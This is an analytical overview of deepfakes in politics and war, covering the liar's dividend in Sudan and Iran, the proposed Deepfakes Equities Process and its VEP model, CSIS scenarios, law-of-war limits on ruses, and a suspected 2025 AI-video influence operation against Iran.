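Doubt also helps guilty people, who can dismiss genuine evidence as fake once people know that convincing fakes exist. Chesney and Citron call this the liar's dividend. Cakiroglu and colleagues give an example from 2025, when the US president blamed AI for footage from the White House that his own staff had already confirmed as genuine.

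Experiments have had mixed results on how well this works. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* summarises one study in which 44% of people who read about a politician's scandal said they would not support the politician. The share was only 32% to 34% among those who then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. When people saw the scandal on video, the same claim made no significant difference. But a newer experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suggests that calling genuine recordings fake can work too.

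### Sudan

The civil war in Sudan, which began in April 2023 between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed replies to two posts on X. In one, from March 2024, an Israeli news presenter shared an AI-generated recording in which the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust.

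Few commenters had recognised the fake, although their distrust made the public look well defended. AI made up only 10.3% of the reasons Mohamed identified for that distrust, while hostility to the source made up 37%. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and objected only to the presenter's account of it. Many commenters might have believed a similar fake from a source they liked.

In the other post, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol falsely claimed that AI had produced a leaked recording of a real conversation he took part in. Of 105 comments, 91.4% rejected his claim and 1.9% accepted it. The most common argument against it was that AI could not imitate several people talking over one another with background noise. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now, so the same lie might convince more people today.

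Both samples are small and unrepresentative. Mohamed collected the most-liked comments on a single post for each sample, so they reflect what that post's audience liked. People who comment may be more political than those who only read, and a comment doesn't necessarily show whether its writer thought the recording was real. Mohamed also counted distrust of the post as a whole, including its caption. The percentages therefore cannot show how many Sudanese people believed either recording.

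A third case had the opposite result. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that the paramilitary leader, known as Hemedti, was dead and that new videos of him were AI-generated. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour. According to Mohamed, 47.4% thought it was fake or were unsure. The liar's dividend seems to depend heavily on whether the audience already wants to believe the lie, since many Sudanese people wanted Hemedti dead but few wanted to rescue Ardol's reputation.

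### Iran

On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian authorities said about 170 people died, including at least 110 schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Investigators later confirmed it was real, as Alimardani and Rigot recount in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that such an accusation only has to create "an interval of doubt", because the correction arrives after people have formed an opinion.

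Alimardani and Rigot also describe a case close to one the report warns about, in which people doubt genuine orders. During the war of June 2025, Israel told residents of Tehran to evacuate certain areas. Many did not know whether to believe the warnings, and AI-generated emergency alerts were circulating at the same time. But AI added to existing distrust, much of which Alimardani and Rigot trace to decades of lies by Iran's government and to Israel's own record. The warnings were also vague, and some came in the middle of the night during an internet blackout. The article argues from cases and does not measure how many people ignored a warning or disbelieved the photograph.

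Some deniers now imitate detection software. After a strike on Tehran's Niloofar Square on 1 March 2026, an X user posted coloured "heatmaps" that supposedly proved a photojournalist's pictures were AI-generated. Experts told anlen and Alimardani that the heatmaps did not look like real forensic results, and a second photographer had photographed the same scene seconds later. In another case, an account ran forensic tools on a screenshot of an Instagram post and declared a New York Times photograph fabricated, in a thread that received more than 600,000 views.

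Accusations that content is AI-generated have become common. Volunteers on X wrote more than 5,000 notes mentioning AI-generated content in the first weeks of the 2026 war, according to Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran*. These made up 7% to 8% of all notes, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election. Because the figures include both correct and false accusations, they don't measure how often liars benefit from people's suspicion of AI.

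In court, a denial can help the accused procedurally even if the judges don't believe it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who faces a recording of an unlawful order and says that someone cloned his voice.

Signing genuine recordings would make such denials harder, but it could hurt people whose recordings are unsigned. Suppose that 90 of 100 damaging recordings are genuine and ten are fake. If none is signed, a viewer should give each a 10% chance of being fake. If 80 of the genuine ones are signed, ten genuine recordings and ten fakes remain unsigned, and the chance that an unsigned recording is fake rises to 50%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this effect as a penalty for not signing.

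In a war, a signature that identifies the person filming could put them in danger. During Iran's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had footage of the protests. Alimardani and Rigot therefore recommend apps such as Proofmode and Tella, which let witnesses control the identifying data attached to their evidence.

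## When a democratic government may use a deepfake itself

Byman and colleagues expect democratic governments to want to use deepfakes themselves, and mostly advise against it. They oppose using deepfakes in public information campaigns, even in reply to an adversary's, because voters need reliable information to govern themselves and because one botched fake could discredit a government's honest answers to hundreds of other false stories. They most want democracies to avoid using deepfakes to divide allies, undermine popular support or polarise societies.

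"Deepfakes and International Conflict" is less strict about intelligence work, where it only advises governments to be wary. It even suggests some uses. A deepfake could show a Russian general ordering troops away from a besieged Ukrainian city so that relief can get in, or a terrorist leader criticising his rivals, which could split their movement. But a withdrawal order that thousands of soldiers see will probably soon be public, so a targeted operation can easily turn into the kind of public deception that the report opposes.

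### The vaccination ruse

The report cites the search for Osama bin Laden as evidence that democracies will be tempted to use deepfakes. The CIA used a vaccination drive in Abbottabad, Pakistan, as cover to find out whether he lived there. American officials apparently thought the information was worth a risk to public trust in vaccines. Byman and colleagues argue that a government willing to take that risk may also accept the risks of a deepfake.

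*Deepfakes and International Conflict* describes the CIA's vaccination drive as a polio programme. According to Scientific American's *How the CIA's Fake Vaccination Campaign Endangers Us All*, it was a sham hepatitis B project meant to collect DNA from bin Laden or his family, and it apparently failed.

Bin Laden died on 2 May 2011, and Pakistanis learned of the ruse that July. The Taliban then used it in a propaganda campaign against vaccines and vaccinators. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimated the damage by comparing how vaccination changed across cohorts of children in different districts. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of support for Islamist groups, relative to districts at the 10th percentile.

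That is a relative decline, so it doesn't show how far vaccination fell in Pakistan as a whole. It also combines the effects of the ruse and of the Taliban's propaganda about it. The combined effect is probably more useful for judging deepfakes, since an adversary would publicise an exposed fake too. The case supports restraint more strongly than the report suggests, because the ruse was exposed within months and apparently gained nothing.

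### How the United States decides what to do with a software flaw

The report models its proposed review on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which deals with zero-day vulnerabilities. These are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so has had no time to fix. An agency that finds one can use it to attack an adversary, or tell the maker, who can then fix it for everyone. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, imagine that the FBI finds a flaw in Microsoft Word:

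1. The FBI notifies the executive secretariat, which the National Security Agency (NSA) usually runs.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies contacts at ten agencies.
3. Any agency with an interest in the flaw says so. The NSA might want to use it against an Iranian drone facility, while parts of the Defense Department might fear that Iran would discover the flaw and use it against the Pentagon.
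4. The agencies try to reach a consensus.
5. If they fail, a majority vote of their Equities Review Board produces a tentative decision.
6. Any agency in the minority can appeal to the National Security Council.

The process has a public charter (United States Government, 2017) that instructs officials to disclose flaws unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

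The proposed Deepfakes Equities Process copies the central idea of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, that an agency must consult others with different interests before it acts. The Brookings report doesn't say who would vote or give final approval, or who counts as a "high-profile" target. It tells officials to weigh costs against benefits but gives them no criteria or scoring system, so two groups could follow the process faithfully and reach opposite decisions.

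Officials who know of a software flaw have to choose between two risks, because the flaw already exists and keeping it secret leaves the public's computers exposed. A deepfake, by contrast, exists only if the government makes it. Byman and colleagues acknowledge this difference in their Lawfare article and add several others. Microsoft would welcome news of a flaw in Word, but a social media company would be hosting the government's forgery without knowing it, and might cooperate less with the government afterwards. Retaliation is also easier with deepfakes, because anyone can make one.

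The most important risk is that a deepfake can mislead the government's own citizens. The report therefore suggests that the decision to use one include officials responsible for domestic effects, and perhaps pollsters with security clearances.

### Five scenarios and six interviews

In March 2024, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian published the criteria in *Government Use of Deepfakes*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation. Daniel Linna, the new co-author, teaches law at Northwestern. The three mainly considered what questions officials should ask before using a deepfake and who should ask them. They wrote five scenarios and discussed them with a retired American general, a retired head of a US intelligence agency, a retired general from Asia, a former White House lawyer, a technology executive and a disinformation specialist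 at a European think tank.

| Scenario | Proposed deepfake | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed election | A repressive foreign leader laughs at protesters' deaths and orders ballot-stuffing | The authors warn that he could blame a foreign plot and gain support |
| Planned genocide | The leader responsible boasts of stealing public money and calls his own followers stupid | Possibly acceptable if nothing else would stop the killing |
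| Planned invasion | The invading country's leader boasts of fooling his people with fake videos | The authors warn that it may not make sense if the country is likely to retaliate |
| Stock market crash | A company's known critic says its technology works | All six opposed government deception on behalf of a company |
| Stolen designs | A drug company stores flawed designs alongside the real one to mislead thieves | Five of the six approved |

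"Deepfakes and International Conflict" draws on six interviews to list seven things to ask about: efficacy, audience, harms, law, target, goal and traceability. Six interviews are too few to show what officials in general think.

### The Putin video

The 2023 Lawfare article describes a hypothetical case that can be used to test the report's guidance. Shortly before an invasion like Russia's in 2022, the US military proposes releasing a deepfake of Vladimir Putin. In it, he brags that he can make Russians believe Nazis run Ukraine and says he cares little about heavy Russian casualties.

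The video might not work. Putin would deny it immediately, and some agencies might argue that it would have more impact after the war began. Officials also have to ask whether they could achieve the same thing honestly. In early 2022 the United States published real intelligence about Russia's plans. This didn't prevent the invasion, but Moscow had no forgery to expose.

The video is meant for the Russian public, so it would have to circulate widely, and Americans would see it too. All six interviewees opposed using deepfakes to influence a government's own population. The former White House lawyer advised against any fake that would attract "lots of eyeballs".

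Russians who protested because of the video could be hurt or killed, and Putin might respond by invading sooner. The law is less of an obstacle. In peacetime, the principle of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another over matters such as its political system or foreign policy. In the CSIS paper, Byman and colleagues think a video like this would probably count as propaganda, which is usually lawful, unless its makers meant it to coerce.

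The target is a head of state, and the paper applies its strictest standard to deepfakes of heads of state. One interviewee said presidents would hesitate because they think about precedent, while their subordinates focus on the objective. The video is meant only to make Russians unhappier about the war, which is a weaker justification than preventing an invasion would be.

Finally, someone would probably trace the video to Washington. Analysts might expose it at once or years later with better software, or an official might boast about it. Genuine American footage of Russian atrocities would then be easier to dismiss.

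These answers are good reasons to reject the video. But the paper doesn't weight the seven questions or say how many bad answers should stop a proposal, so a determined president could still approve the video.

A more targeted fake would reach fewer people. In *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024) suggest planting a video, for Putin alone to see, in which a Russian general sounds disloyal. Putin would have his own reasons to keep the video secret. But he might also purge his officers or speed up the invasion, so a smaller audience doesn't necessarily mean less harm.

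### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war allows a good deal of deception. Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses, such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, which mislead an enemy without breaking any rule of armed conflict. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a collection of expert views on how international law applies to cyber operations, also counts false orders that appear to come from the enemy's own side as ruses. The deepfake of a Russian general ordering a withdrawal would therefore probably be lawful, and so would a fake video of Zelenskyy ordering his soldiers to surrender.

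Perfidy is different because it exploits legal protections. The deceiver leads enemies to believe that the law protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, and intends to betray that belief. The CSIS paper cites the manual's example of an email that invites enemy forces to meet a Red Cross representative and leads them into an ambush. A deepfake of a Red Cross official making the same invitation would also be perfidy. Even a permitted ruse must take account of civilians, so a fake order that sent an armoured column through a crowded town might still be unlawful.

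John Tramazzo, a US Army lawyer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that the military should develop deepfakes for battlefield deception, for example to make a commander seem to be in several places at once. Short of armed conflict, he thinks the damage to American credibility outweighs any benefit. Limiting deepfakes to armed conflict is an easier rule to apply than the seven questions, and it would exclude the Putin video. It would also exclude a peacetime fake meant to prevent a genocide, though such a fake might make sense according to the CSIS paper.

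### Who would decide

The CSIS paper proposes a "deepfake equities commission", chaired by a senior director of the National Security Council. The Pentagon, the State Department, the Treasury, the Justice Department and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies would each have a representative. A member of civil society with a security clearance might also join to represent the public. The commission would start from a presumption against using deepfakes, and the president would have to approve any exception. During a war, the president could delegate that power to the defence secretary or another senior official.

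The civilian member is the most useful addition to the VEP model because intelligence officers have little reason to think about a deepfake's effects at home. Suppose an agency wants to fake evidence that a dictator is persecuting a minority. Byman and colleagues point out that members of that minority living in the United States would fear for their relatives and might lobby Congress on the basis of a lie. A health specialist might add that a government caught lying abroad will find it harder to persuade its own citizens to get vaccinated.

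In the Lawfare podcast *How Should Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Lostri, Byman and colleagues, 2024), Byman said he did not know who in government should represent the public's interest in reliable information. When the interviewer, Eugenia Lostri, asked whether a committee could act quickly enough in an emergency, Byman replied that committees speed up as they build on earlier decisions. He gave the example of the targeted killing of terrorist leaders, which at first received the highest-level attention but, "for better or worse", became a routine procedure.

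That answer suggests that a review process could make deepfakes routine as well. The CSIS paper anticipates approving some categories of use in advance. The authors defend the process by arguing that agencies will want deepfakes anyway, and that without it each would make its own rules. This defence is reasonable if the commission often refuses requests, but outsiders might never know whether it did. The authors call the VEP "murky", since most public knowledge of it comes from the 2017 charter. They want the new process to be public even when individual operations are secret, but they don't propose publishing how many requests it approves.

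A government's use of a deepfake may also not stay secret. On the podcast, Byman imagined an official who wanted credit or a bigger budget explaining six months later how the United States had fooled Putin. If several agencies review the plan, more people could leak it. The authors offer no solution except to assume from the start that the truth will come out.

An agency might also avoid the commission. Covert action requires a "finding", a formal presidential authorisation. The former White House lawyer said that if a president had already approved one, the CIA alone would decide whether to use a deepfake. Tramazzo thinks military deepfakes probably don't need a finding, because a 2018 change in US law treats secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities. So the commission would have little control unless the president ordered both the CIA and the military to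 go through it.

The interviewees disagreed about whether to answer deepfakes with deepfakes. The technology executive would never use them first, but would respond to an adversary's by flooding the internet with them. A military leader from outside the United States also thought retaliation might be acceptable. The former White House lawyer preferred to expose the adversary's fake and use cyber operations to stop its spread. The CSIS paper lists retaliation among the uses that interviewees largely accepted, which is more permissive than the Brookings report's advice. The authors' May 2024 article more cautiously suggests that democracies could respond with clearly labelled deepfakes, to teach people how easy they are to make. A labelled fake doesn't deceive its audience, so this advice is much closer to the original rule.

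Lostri also asked why the process should cover only deepfakes. Byman agreed that it could cover all deliberate disinformation, but said deepfakes were new and potentially more powerful. The experiments that found fake video no more persuasive than text weaken that argument. Under the current proposal, if the commission rejected an agency's deepfake, the agency could forge a letter with the same message without any review.

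### An international code of conduct

"Deepfakes and International Conflict" also suggests an international agreement on how governments use deepfakes, perhaps through the United Nations. It argues that even states already using them might accept limits on fakes that disrupt industry or health care. Subrahmanian said on the podcast that the United States might do well to keep deepfakes as an option unless all adversaries gave them up.

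The report's precedent is the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, or Budapest Convention, which it calls "flawed and imperfect". The convention requires countries to outlaw offences such as hacking and helps their police share evidence, but it doesn't limit what one government's intelligence service may do to another country. Russia never joined it. The voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2015 are a closer model because they address governments. Any code would still be hard to enforce, since a state could deny making a fake and investigators might not be able to prove otherwise.

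### What democracies have done

The US military was already interested in deepfakes when the Brookings report came out. In October 2022, US Special Operations Command added them to a public list of technologies it wanted, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* (2023). The command hoped to use them to "generate messages and influence operations via non-traditional channels", and was accepting proposals through 2025. The request is not evidence that the command ever used a deepfake video, but Pentagon contractors had already used AI-generated faces on fake social media accounts.

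Chris Meserole, a co-author of the report, told The Intercept that the Pentagon "should not be fighting fire with fire" and that any targeted military or intelligence use would need review and oversight. In May 2024, the authors were still urging the government to set up such a review.

A 2025 operation against Iran is a more serious test. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), an investigation by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to revolt. On 23 June, Israeli aircraft bombed Tehran's Evin Prison, where Iran holds political prisoners, between 11:17 and 12:18. At 12:05, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video that seemed to show the strike on the prison entrance. Several international news outlets republished it before BBC Persian identified it as fake.

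From 12:36, the accounts told people in Tehran that the area was safe and that they should go and free the prisoners. The appeal failed, and most of these posts attracted almost no genuine engagement, although one had 46,000 views.

Fittarelli and colleagues think an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network. The timing suggests its operators knew about the strike in advance, and Israel's foreign minister reposted the video. They could not prove who was responsible and considered American involvement possible but less likely. Dawn reported that a parallel investigation by Israeli newspapers had found Israeli-funded campaigns in Persian that used AI and fake personas to promote Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah.

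If Israel was responsible, a democracy used a deepfake for almost exactly the kind of public campaign the Brookings report opposes. The operation also does badly on the seven questions, because its audience was an entire country, it urged civilians to approach a prison that aircraft had just bombed, and researchers had linked it to Israel within four months. Some CSIS interviewees were comfortable with deepfakes that illustrate real events, and the strike on Evin was real. But the fake did little to inform anyone, since the earliest apparently genuine video of the aftermath that Citizen Lab found on X appeared one minute later. It also gave people a reason to doubt the real footage.
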